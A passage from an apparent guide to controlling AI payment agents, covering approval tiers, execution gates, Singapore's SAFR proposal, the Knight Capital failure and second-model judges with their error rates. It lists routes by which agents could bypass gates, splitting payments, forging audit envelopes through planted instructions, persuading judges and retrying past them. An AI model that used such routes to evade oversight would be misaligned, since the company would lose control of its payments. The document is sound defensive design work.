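*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines three triggers in one rule. The agent must ask a person if its estimated chance of success is below a set level, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit.

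This rule would not work for the payment company if applied literally. Hsu and colleagues class moving funds as irreversible, so all 2,000 payments a day would have to wait for a person. AWS's top tier has the same problem. The company needs a value threshold instead, which means accepting that some small payments will go wrong and the money may not be recovered. That is a decision about risk appetite, so the company's leadership should make it rather than the agent's developers.

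Koch and Wellbrock are more cautious and list autonomous high-value payments among the unsuitable starting points for a smaller company. They prefer to have an agent check each invoice against the order and the delivery record and report any exceptions. A company could begin this way and let the agent make small payments once it has evidence of how often the agent is wrong.

The low-confidence trigger should only add approval requirements, not waive them. Low confidence is a good reason to have a person review even a small payment. A large payment should need approval however confident the agent is, because an agent deceived by a convincing forged invoice may be very confident.

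Some high-impact actions must happen before a person could review them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person would need to review it. A card-fraud system has only milliseconds to decline a purchase, so the bank must either let it act within preset rules or not automate the decision. Supplier invoices usually fall due in days or weeks, which leaves plenty of time for a person to approve them.

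### Tiers for the payment agent

The example agent makes its 2,000 payments in an eight-hour day, or 250 an hour. Most suppliers bill in euros, and the company sets its approval threshold at €10,000. Four per cent of payments, or 80 a day, are above the threshold. The other 1,920 average €1,500 and total €2.88 million a day. As before, 0.2% of payments are wrong, or four a day.

| Action | Possible loss | Can the company undo it? | How often | How an error comes to light | Tier |
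|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice or order | None directly | Nothing to undo | Thousands a day | Through a later action | Act alone |
| Pay up to €10,000 to an established account | €1,500 on average | Only if the bank or recipient returns the money | 1,920 a day | Evening comparison with invoices | Act alone, up to a cumulative limit |
| Put an invoice on hold | A late fee; the supplier waits for its money | Yes, but not the delay | A few a day | The supplier complains | Act and notify |
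| Change a supplier's email address | None at first, but it can help a later fraud | Yes | A few a day | Messages go unanswered | Act and notify |
| Pay more than €10,000 | The full amount | Only if the bank or recipient returns the money | 80 a day | Evening comparison with invoices | Wait for approval |
| Pay any amount to an account that is new or has changed in the past 30 days | The full amount | Only if the bank or recipient returns the money | A few a day | The real supplier complains | Wait for approval |
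| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment to that supplier | Yes, until the next payment | A few a week | The supplier complains, perhaps weeks later | Wait for approval |
| Change its own permissions or limits | Any of the above | Only the setting itself | Never needed | Perhaps not at all | Prohibited |

A value threshold alone would miss the change of bank details, because the change has no value to compare with €10,000. If a supplier sends 20 invoices a month for €1,500 each, one wrong account number could divert €30,000 before the supplier asks about the missing payments. The evening comparison might find nothing, because every payment would match a real invoice. The payments would also pass the company's check that each account is on the approved supplier list, because the agent would have changed the list.

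The threshold sends the largest payments to reviewers but misses most of the errors. The 80 payments a day that need approval are worth at least €800,000, more than a fifth of all the money the agent sends. But if large and small payments are equally likely to be wrong, reviewers will see only 40 of the 1,000 wrong payments a year. The other 960, at an average of €1,500 each, add up to €1.44 million a year before any recoveries. Small payments in the lowest tier therefore still need other controls, such as the second model, to catch errors.

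The agent's speed also matters. If a software fault made it send every payment to the wrong account, about 240 payments below the threshold, worth €360,000 in total, would go out in an hour, and none would need approval.

### Payments that stay under the threshold

Suppose the agent pays a €27,000 invoice in three instalments of €9,000. Each instalment is below the €10,000 approval threshold, so nobody approves any of them. The control should work whether a fraudster arranged this, the supplier agreed to instalments, or the agent split the payment to finish its work by Friday.

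The company could compare the full invoice with the threshold, so that all three instalments wait for approval. A fraudster could get round this by sending three separate invoices for €9,000 each, so the company also needs a cumulative limit. For example, a payment could wait for approval if it would bring the total sent to one bank account over 30 days above €10,000. The first €9,000 would still go out, but the second payment would bring the total to €18,000 and would need approval. Counting by bank account rather than supplier name also covers a fraudster who uses several names. Hsu and colleagues include such limits, which they call transaction and velocity caps, among the controls on an agent's tools.

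An honest supplier with average invoices of €1,500 would also reach the limit on its seventh payment in 30 days, and many regular suppliers might do so every month. The company could give each established supplier a higher limit based on its usual business, but a fraudster who took over a supplier's account could then steal more before anyone checked.

### Harmless steps that combine

A fraudster posing as a supplier could email the company and ask the agent to update the supplier's email address. The agent makes the change and notifies the finance team, who see nothing unusual. A week later the fraudster asks to change the supplier's bank details. The agent emails the address on file for confirmation, and the fraudster confirms. The approver sees a confirmation from the address on file and approves the change.

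Here the company needs a re-rating rule, so that earlier steps can raise the tier of a later one. If the supplier's contact details have changed in the past 30 days, a change of bank details could require a second approver and a phone call to the number in the original contract. The 30-day rule in the table works similarly for the payment that follows.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule of this type on 2,158 recorded agent runs. Once an agent had read data, the rule assigned the highest level to any action that could send information outside, unless the destination was on an approved list. They could identify the action responsible for a successful attack in 29 runs. Their rule would have required approval for all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have required it for 18. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, their rule would have required 1,904 approvals,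 nine more than the simpler rule.

The result is encouraging, but all 11 extra detections depended on treating a web page visit as a way to leak data. The runs also came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and replaying them cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

Combinations of actions are harder to see when several agents share the work. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent that retrieves data, another that builds a transaction and a third that submits it, so no single agent can make a payment alone. Ramasamy, who responded to the FSB consultation as an individual, argued that the real unit of risk is the hand-off between agents, where information and accountability can get lost. The payment company can address much of this concern by attaching to each payment a history of what every agent has done to the invoice, the supplier record and the bank account.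 The payment's tier then depends on that full history, whichever agent submits it.

### Permissions that grow

An assessment can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Suppose the company rated its agent when the agent could only read supplier records. Six months later, the IT department gives it permission to correct postal addresses, and the same permission covers bank account numbers. The agent can now change a supplier's bank details, one of the riskiest actions in the table, but nobody has put that action in a tier.

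The FSB draft recommends repeating risk assessments periodically and after certain events, such as an incident. Hsu and colleagues list changes that would normally void an assessment, including a more consequential class of action, the removal of a critical control, and a change of model that could alter the agent's tested behaviour. They also consider making every assessment expire after a set number of days unless someone renews it. Expiry would catch changes that nobody reported, but it would also mean renewing assessments for agents that had not changed.

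For the payment agent, software could compare the agent's current permissions with the approved list every night. Any new permission would go into the approval tier until someone rated it, so the agent could not change an account number unsupervised even if the IT department forgot to report the new permission. The agent must not be able to edit the list or its own permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system of agents for scientific computing that has a similar precaution. The agents can edit files freely in a user's project folders but must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, because such a change could alter their own permissions.

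## Checking an action before it is carried out

An execution gate enforces the company's tiers and permissions by checking each proposed payment against them before the money can leave. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes that the model work out what to do and an independent component decide whether the agent may do it. A mistaken or manipulated model can then propose any action but cannot approve it.

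### From proposal to payment

For the supplier-payment agent, the process has seven steps.

1. **The agent submits a structured proposal.** It fills in fixed fields for its own identity, the action, the invoice number, the supplier's account, the amount and the currency. The gate never has to interpret a sentence such as "pay Friday's invoices".
2. **The gate confirms identity and authority.** It checks that the agent is on the company's register and that the finance team has authorised it to pay invoices.
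3. **The gate applies rules and running totals.** It looks up the invoice, the supplier list and recent payments in the company's own records, and does not rely on the agent's description of them.
4. **The gate decides.** It allows the payment, blocks it or escalates it to a person.
5. **The gate ties any approval to the exact payment.** An approval for €1,500 to one account is worthless for €1,600, or for any other account.
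6. **A separate component makes the payment.** It holds the bank credentials, which the agent never sees, and it acts only on a valid approval.
7. **The gate records the decision**, including the payments it blocked.

Authority needs its own check because an agent can have its facts right and still lack permission to act. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) describes this as a distinct failure of financial agents, in which the agent treats relevant and accurate information as permission. For example, a warehouse manager might email the agent that a machine has arrived and the supplier wants to be paid. Both statements may be true, but the manager may have no authority to release a payment.

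For the fifth step, the gate can compute a hash, a short code derived from the payment's details that changes if any detail changes. The paying component recomputes the hash just before it sends the money and stops the payment if the two hashes differ. Each approval should also expire after a set time and work only once, so that the agent can't use it to pay the same invoice twice.

Running totals need similar care. If two proposals to pay the same invoice arrive at the same time, the gate may treat the invoice as unpaid both times and allow both. It can avoid this by reserving the money as soon as it allows the first payment, without waiting for the bank to confirm it.

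### One rule and three payments

The company's main rule might look like this. The gate reads it from the top and stops at the first line that applies.

```
check(payment):
    if the agent is unregistered or may not pay invoices:     BLOCK
    if the invoice is not in the company's records:           BLOCK
    if the account differs from the supplier list:            BLOCK
    if the amount exceeds the invoice's unpaid balance:       BLOCK

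    if the full invoice is over €10,000:                      ESCALATE
    if the account is new or changed in the past 30 days:     ESCALATE
    if this amount + payments to the account in the past
       30 days would exceed the supplier's limit:             ESCALATE

    otherwise:                                                ALLOW
```

Suppose the agent proposes three payments to established suppliers, each with a 30-day limit of €15,000 and an account that matches the supplier list.

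| Proposed payment | Unpaid balance | Already sent in the past 30 days | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,500 | €1,500 | €6,000 | Allow: the new total would be €7,500 |
| €9,000 | €9,000 | €8,000 | Escalate: the new total would be €17,000 |
| €2,200 | €0, because the company paid on Tuesday | €3,000 | Block: the company owes nothing |

The €9,000 payment may be valid, and a person can check. The €2,200 payment would be a duplicate, so a reviewer doesn't need to look at it. If the company's records are wrong and Tuesday's payment never went through, someone should correct the records and let the agent propose the payment again. If staff could approve blocked payments, every block would become an escalation.

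The rule would still allow payment of a €1,500 invoice from an approved supplier for goods that nobody ordered, provided someone had entered the invoice in the records. The company could prevent this by also requiring a matching order and delivery record. The gate's catch rate therefore depends on how many of the four wrong payments a day break a rule the company has written.

### Singapore's proposal for financial agents

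A white paper from Singapore applies much the same design to finance. MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. "Runtime" means the period when the agent is at work, rather than testing before deployment or auditing afterwards. HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa were among the eight industry members that helped write it, according to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells software for monitoring requests between programs.

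SAFR is an industry proposal, not a supervisory expectation. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR does not anticipate what future guidance will require. MAS can therefore hold a bank to its October guidelines on AI risk but not to SAFR, although a bank might use SAFR to implement some of those guidelines.

Banks check a model before deployment and audit its results later, but often nothing checks an action at the moment the agent takes it. The paper responds to this gap. It also criticises firms for escalating decisions to people through "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag" with no deadline or audit record.

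SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision by an agent and its execution. The agent's proposal travels in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* lists four components that work on this record:

- **Agent identity** matches the proposal to a registered agent before any other check begins.
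- **The controls repository** holds the institution's rules, drawn from its policies, regulation, product terms and the instructions of users.
- **The disposition engine** compares the action with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
- **The audit log** keeps every decision in a form that people can add to but cannot alter without leaving a trace.

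Under the fourth outcome, "observe", the action goes ahead but the system flags it for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore. This makes it a detective control inside a preventive one. It would suit a change to a supplier's postal address but not a payment that the company may never get back.

Five factors guide the choice of outcome: reversibility, financial materiality, severity for customers, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. The first three resemble the factors that the payment company used to set its tiers. Novelty is harder to apply because, as Boksic notes, a firm has to know what normal behaviour looks like before it can spot a departure. The payment company could learn this from a few months of past payments.

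For each decision, the audit log must record the envelope as the agent submitted it, the authority the engine checked it against, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time spent at each stage. An investigator could then learn why the gate allowed a bad payment, even if nobody could explain why the model proposed it.

The envelope's weakness is that the agent may write it. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who plants instructions in the agent's inputs could produce a false but internally consistent account of the checks the agent performed. A firm can install SAFR so that the agent writes the envelope before each action, or so that a gateway intercepts the requests that existing agents send to outside systems. A gateway can record what the agent actually requested, so the firm can check the agent's account against independent evidence. Boksic's employer would benefit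 if firms wanted such evidence, but the argument doesn't depend on who supplies it.

The white paper includes case studies from firms such as Ant International, Manulife, Mastercard and Visa, covering payments, wealth management and work with clients. These are good evidence that firms can build such a checkpoint, but weak evidence of how many errors it stops, since some of the firms also helped to write the proposal.

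A firm also has to show outsiders what its gate enforces. Hsu and colleagues argue that a system like SAFR checks individual actions but doesn't state, in a form others can examine, what the deployment as a whole may do. They would pair the gate with their written record of what each agent may do. For the payment agent, an auditor could check the gate's rules against that record.

### The older rule for stockbrokers

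US stockbrokers with direct access to an exchange have had to run gates of this type since 2011. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the requirement as Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, orders outside sensible bounds for price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The size check must work both for single orders and for bursts of orders over a short period.

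All three have close equivalents in the payment gate. So does the rule's treatment of authority, which requires a broker to limit access to trading systems to people and accounts it has approved in advance. The SEC's adopting release, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), in the Federal Register, explains that surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades, so the SEC required detective controls as well as the pre-trade gate.

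The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. Before the rule, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's name without passing through its checks. *Market Access*, a page from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, describes this "naked" access as effectively prohibited, because the broker must now apply its controls before the trade. The payment company should likewise set its own limits rather than leave them to the agent's supplier.

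Brokers still make mistakes when checking orders before they are carried out. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists firms that left certain types of order out of their price controls, set unreasonable limits, or relied on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked. Despite these flaws, each firm could have truthfully told an assessor that it had checks in place.

The securities rule also requires a review at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. No similar rule covers most agents that pay suppliers, but this one shows that a regulator can require automated checks before an action is carried out, even in a market that moves much faster than accounts payable.

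### What a missing gate cost Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to the market. These facts come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

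The software was a router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. When Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, a technician missed one, which still held code for a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused that function's switch, so orders meant to trigger the new function triggered the old one on the eighth server.

The old code originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. Knight moved that counter in 2005 without retesting the code, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others, and eventually lost more than $450 million.

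Knight checked for erroneous orders before they reached the router, so its controls covered the 212 genuine orders but not the millions that the router then created. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control "immediately prior to the submission of orders to the market". Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the fault almost at once.

The account where the unwanted shares built up also had a $2 million position limit, but it wasn't connected to the router, so exceeding it did not stop any orders. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades had taken place. It sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from.

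Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old code there as well. Before the market opened that morning, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody had designed those emails as alerts and staff did not act on them.

Knight later agreed to pay $12 million, much less than its trading loss, in the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

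A simple second check of the installation could also have prevented the whole event, as the SEC noted. But that check would have caught only this mistake, while an enforced limit on the firm's total position would have capped the loss from unforeseen faults as well. For the payment company, that is the better reason to place a gate directly before the bank. A check on the agent's instructions, or on the invoices it reads, would miss payments created by a fault later in the process.

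### When one correction undoes another approval

A company may need several gates. One might check whether the agent has authority, another whether the budget covers the cost, and a third whether the information behind the action is sound. If each gate can only allow or block the action, the gates are easy to combine. The action goes ahead only if all of them allow it, and their order does not affect the result.

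A gate that corrects an action can invalidate a check that an earlier gate has already made. Suppose the agent proposes to pay a dollar invoice and converts it at an old exchange rate to €9,600. The authority gate allows the payment because only payments above €10,000 need a person's approval. The evidence gate then replaces the old rate with today's, which raises the payment to €10,300. Both gates have worked as designed, but the payment goes out without the approval it now needs.

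In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, Besanson (2026) calls this problem coupling between controls. The paper tests a remedy in which the system makes any corrections first, recalculates everything that depends on them, and then runs every gate again on the final action. Besanson used a simulated purchasing process, built on real retail data, to compare this remedy with checking once. The simulation used no AI model, and Besanson added the data errors artificially. Each test ran with 30 seeds, which are starting numbers that vary the random parts of a simulation.

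In one scenario, the spending cap was between an order's value before correction and its value after. For example, one order rose from 31.06 to 40.02 against a cap of 35.54. In one run of 10,164 decisions, the one-pass method let through 239 orders that broke a rule by the time they took effect. Over the 30 seeds, the one-pass method and the method with a recheck differed on an average of about 208 decisions per run. An audit of the method with a recheck found no violations on any seed.

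Besanson designed the scenario to provoke the failure, so the rate of 239 in 10,164 does not measure how often it happens in real companies. The zero result is more useful, but it depends on conditions that a real system may not meet. For example, nothing relevant may change between the final check and the action, and applying a correction twice must have the same result as applying it once.

The sequence of corrections can also matter. Suppose a purchasing agent wants 100 parts, the budget has €6,000 left, and the agent is using an old price of €50 when the real price is €80. If the system corrects the price first, the order costs €8,000 and the budget gate cuts it to 75 parts. If the budget gate runs first, it passes the order at €5,000, and the price correction then puts the order €2,000 over budget. Besanson's two correcting gates gave different results in 86 of 243 test cases when their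 sequence changed. A company that uses such gates should set their sequence in advance and record it as part of its policy.

Adding up or averaging the gates' verdicts is another mistake, because a vetoed action can still pass. Suppose three gates each score an action 1 for a pass and 0 for a veto, and the company allows any action with a total of 2 or more. An unauthorized action can then pass because its budget and evidence are in order. In general, a vetoed action can pass whenever the other gates' scores can add up to the threshold. In this example a threshold of 2.5 would prevent that, but it is simpler to let any gate block the action.

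Combining the gates did not help catch errors that none of them covered. In one run, the three gates together flagged none of the 329 artificial errors that were plausible but wrong values. The gates never held up a clean, authorised order that was within budget, but the simulation's rules were exact and its clean data contained no errors. A real company's supplier list contains mistakes, so its gate will raise some false alarms.

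One of Besanson's hypotheses failed in part. When the evidence gate rejects a value, it substitutes one that it accepted earlier. If that earlier value was plausible but wrong, the gate can introduce an error as a correction. In the daily purchasing process this happened about 14.7 times per run. Besanson tried two defences. Trusting a value only after three consistent readings in a row cut the average to 0.2, and using the median of the last three readings cut it to 1.83.

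The hypothesis was that both defences would reduce the number of bad substitutions on every seed. They did in the daily process but not in a smaller weekly one, where some seeds had no bad substitutions to reduce. The weekly average still fell from 1.83 to 0.07 with one defence and 0.13 with the other. The defences therefore probably work in the weekly process too, but it has too few cases to judge their reliability with much confidence.

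A payment gate that replaced an unfamiliar account number with the last one it had accepted would carry the same danger, because a fraudster's account that got through once could become the trusted one. The company can avoid most of these problems by having its gate block faulty proposals and never correct them. The gate gives the reason for the block, and the agent submits a new proposal, which goes through every check from the start. The extra attempt takes time, but that matters little for invoices due next week.

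An approval can become outdated before the action is carried out. A manager may approve a payment on Monday, and the supplier's bank details may change on Tuesday before the money leaves. The component that makes the payment should therefore have the gate repeat its checks just before execution, with the manager's decision as one input. The company may also tighten its rules after the approval. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* suggests recording the hash of the current policy so that the system can reject an approval based on an old version.

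### Fixed rules or a model's judgment

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and an assessor can read it. Fixed rules suit questions with exact answers, such as whether €10,300 is more than €10,000. A language model might answer that correctly nearly every time, but there is no reason to accept even a small error rate when ordinary software makes the comparison perfectly.

Rules work poorly for questions of meaning. For example, the company can't write a simple rule to determine whether "consultancy services, phase two" describes work it wanted. A second model may help. To limit the damage from that model's mistakes, the company can let it block or escalate payments that the rules allow, but never release payments that the rules block.

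### When the gate itself fails

A gate can crash or lose its connection to the supplier list. A gate that fails closed then blocks every action until it recovers, while one that fails open lets actions go ahead unchecked. SynthOrg, a software project for running groups of agents, describes its design as fail-closed, with a rule engine that must evaluate every action first.

If the gate fails closed for an hour, the payment agent only delays invoices that are due in days or weeks. If it fails open, 250 payments go through unchecked in that hour. On an ordinary day, an average of one payment every two hours is wrong. The losses could be much larger if an attacker disabled the gate on purpose, or if the fault that stopped the gate also affected the agent. In the earlier example, a fault that sent every payment to the wrong account led to €360,000 leaving in an hour.

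The choice is different if inaction is dangerous. If an agent's task is to shut down an overheating machine, a gate that fails closed could block the shutdown and let the machine catch fire. The company should set the default separately for each action.

Failure can also be partial. Knight's monitoring tool kept running on 1 August, but its figures lagged behind the trades. A payment gate that reads yesterday's totals would appear to work while allowing payments well over the limit. The gate should check the age of its data and treat old data as a failure.

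Failing closed also creates pressure to switch the gate off, for example when it has been down for three days and suppliers are threatening to stop deliveries. The company needs a manual procedure ready for such outages, with a second person checking each payment.

### Ways around the gate

A gate controls only the actions that pass through it. *Execution Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Infrastructure*, a white paper from the vendor 11/11 AI, states that ungoverned execution "is not possible within the governed perimeter". That claim does not cover actions outside the perimeter. If the agent has a web browser and a saved password for the bank's website, it can pay an invoice without going through the gate. An old access key left in a settings file, or a second agent with its own connection to the bank, would also allow payments to bypass the gate.

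Keeping the credentials in the separate paying component closes many of these routes, because the agent has nothing to pay with. SynthOrg's design similarly keeps credentials out of the text the model reads, so that nobody can trick the model into revealing or misusing them. The bank can help by accepting instructions only from the paying component. An assessor should still test for other routes, since a system diagram will show only the ones its designers know about.

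An attacker who can edit the gate's rules could defeat it by raising the €10,000 threshold to €10 million. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* proposes that a set number of committee members approve any change to an agent's mandate, and that the change take effect only after a delay, so that others have time to notice and object.

### The cost in time

Every check adds some delay, so firms in fast securities trading use specialised chips to run the checks required by Rule 15c3-5. Hildyard, a commentator quoted in the trade publication Markets Media, asked whether such controls can be effective when firms have a reason to make them as quick, "and therefore simple", as possible.

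The payment company has more time. Its agent makes a payment about every 14 seconds, and a gate that compares a few records will usually take less than a second, so there is time to look up the order and the delivery record as well. Even a check that takes a minute would be harmless if the gate could handle several payments at once.

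## Using a second AI model as judge or critic

A second language model can help with questions of meaning that a gate's fixed rules can't settle. For example, it can compare an invoice for "consultancy services, phase two" with the contract and the original order to assess whether anyone at the company wanted those services. The model can act as a judge, which passes, blocks or escalates the payment, or as a critic, which points out faults in the agent's proposal. In a critic loop, the agent revises the proposal and the critic reviews it again, up to a set limit.

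A critic loop is a control only if a judge, a gate or a person decides what happens when the loop ends. Otherwise, the agent can still pay an invoice after leaving three rounds of the critic's objections unanswered. No framework discussed earlier requires a judge or a critic, so the case for using one depends on how many errors it catches and how much good work it delays.

### Designing the review

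For the supplier-payment agent, the two designs might look like this.

| Design choice | Judge | Critic loop |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | The proposed payment, invoice, order, delivery record and account history | The same, plus its own earlier objections |
| Written criteria | Reasons to block or escalate, such as a missing order | Faults to look for, and the evidence that would resolve each one |
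| Output | Pass, block or escalate, with a reason | Specific objections |
| Limit on rounds | Three proposals per invoice | Two revisions |
| If agent and reviewer still disagree | The payment waits for a person | The payment waits for a person |

**What the judge sees.** Two AI companies have published detailed designs for judges of coding agents, and they made different choices. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that replaces a person's approval of riskier actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own commentary or the results its tools return. Leaving out the commentary prevents the agent from using it to persuade the judge to make a bad decision, and leaving out the tool results keeps instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page from reaching the judge. Anthropic found that adding both kinds of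 text made the judge worse at catching unauthorised actions. However, without the tool results, the judge can't check where the agent got its information. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job by number, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer for the coding agent Codex receives tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts, but rarely does.

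The payment company can't copy Anthropic's choice exactly, because a judge that never saw the invoice would have little to assess. But a fraudster may have written the invoice, so the company could also show the judge the order, delivery record and account history, which the company's own software fetches. It could leave out the agent's explanation of why the payment is fine.

Anthropic gives its judge written criteria in a fixed template with three parts that users can edit: what counts as trusted, what to block, and which exceptions to allow. The default has more than 20 blocking rules. The judge must also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. A judge that reviews payments needs a similar rule, for instance that confirming a delivery does not authorise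 a payment.

A judge that can only pass or block has to guess when a case is unclear. In the experiments in *The Agent Knew* (2026), a model that approved or refused agents' requests was safe when told to refuse unclear ones, but it also blocked authorised work. When it could send unclear requests to a person, it kept the full benefit and escalated 25% of requests. At that rate, the example agent would escalate 500 payments a day, so the company would need records good enough to make unclear cases much rarer.

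The judge can also fail to answer. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a judge that fails closed, so an invalid answer, an error or a timeout blocks the action.

Limiting retries matters because each one gives a wrong payment another chance to be approved. If a judge misses 20% of wrong payments and attempts are independent, an agent allowed three attempts would get 49% of them through. Attempts at the same payment are probably not independent, so the true figure should be lower, but a company that allows unlimited retries does not know what share of wrong payments its judge catches. Anthropic hands control to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if nobody is there. OpenAI interrupts Codex after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

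In Codex, a person who disagrees with the reviewer's refusal can overrule it for one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes through review, and the reviewer can refuse again if company policy doesn't allow the user to override that kind of refusal. The payment company could use the same narrow override, so that a manager who releases one disputed invoice does not also release the supplier's next one.

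In practice, a judge that gives its reasons also serves partly as a critic. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI report that Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, one guard blocked 109 calls, and the task still reached a safe result after 100 of those blocks. But a revised payment has to pass every gate again.

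### Catch rates and false alarms

A judge's effect depends on three numbers: the share of actions that are wrong (p), the share of wrong actions the judge catches (its catch rate, c), and the share of acceptable actions it stops (its false-alarm rate, f).

- Share of all actions that are wrong and still pass: p(1 − c)
- Share of alarms that are right: pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

For the example agent, p is 0.2%, or four of its 2,000 payments a day. Suppose the judge has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. On average it stops 3.2 of the four wrong payments each day and lets 0.8 through, which cuts the wrong payments made from about 1,000 a year to about 200. It also stops 2% of the 1,996 good payments, or about 40 a day, so only about 7% of the payments it stops are wrong.

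At a false-alarm rate of 2%, 93% of the judge's alarms are false, because there are 499 good payments for every wrong one. For half the alarms to be right at the same catch rate, the judge could stop no more than about 0.16% of good payments. A judge with the 2% rate still saves a lot of work, provided the person reviewing its alarms can stay alert when most of them are false. Spending two minutes on each of its 43 daily alarms takes about an hour and a half, compared with 67 hours to check every payment.

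The company also has to measure the judge's catch rate on the wrong payments that get past its gate. Suppose the gate already stops two of the four wrong payments a day, such as duplicates. Only two wrong payments a day then reach the judge, and the share of its alarms that are right falls to about 4%. Its catch rate may fall too, because the gate has removed the easy cases. A supplier's figure of 80% for all wrong payments would then overstate what the judge adds.

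### Two judges that make the same mistake

Suppose the company adds a second judge, also with a catch rate of 80%, and stops a payment if either judge objects. If their errors are independent, the second judge catches 80% of what the first one misses. Together they miss 20% × 20%, or 4% of wrong payments, which is about 40 a year. But if their errors are correlated, the second judge might catch only half of what the first one misses, even though each still catches 80% on its own. Together they would then miss 20% × 50%, or 10%, which is about 100 a year.

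The second judge also adds false alarms. If these are independent too, the pair will stop about 79 good payments a day instead of 40.

The evidence suggests that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A company that upgrades both its agent and its judge may therefore get fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them may be common to both models.

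Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of judges loses in this way. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the correct one. Kohli then converted the panel into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

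Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise it above about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On another set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main test, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

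The figure of 2.18 doesn't transfer directly to payments, because these judges were assessing sentences that people often disagree about too. Kohli also used majority votes, whereas the payment company would let either judge stop a payment. But the result is a good reason to check how often two judges miss the same payments before multiplying their miss rates.

Letting judges confer doesn't solve the problem. *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (The Cat Anomaly, 2026) describes a study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models review 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Together, the eight reviews agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would have. After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones. Human reviewers can also be wrong, so these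 results measure agreement rather than accuracy. Still, the payment company should collect each judge's verdict before showing it anyone else's.

### What makes a second opinion more independent

Using a second model from **another model family** helps, but only modestly. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about two percentage points more often than other pairs on one leaderboard, and about seven points more often on another. A shared underlying architecture added nearly eight points on the second leaderboard. These differences are small compared with the agreement that all models share. A Google model and one from the AI company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found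 correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge, and choosing more advanced versions did not remove the correlation.

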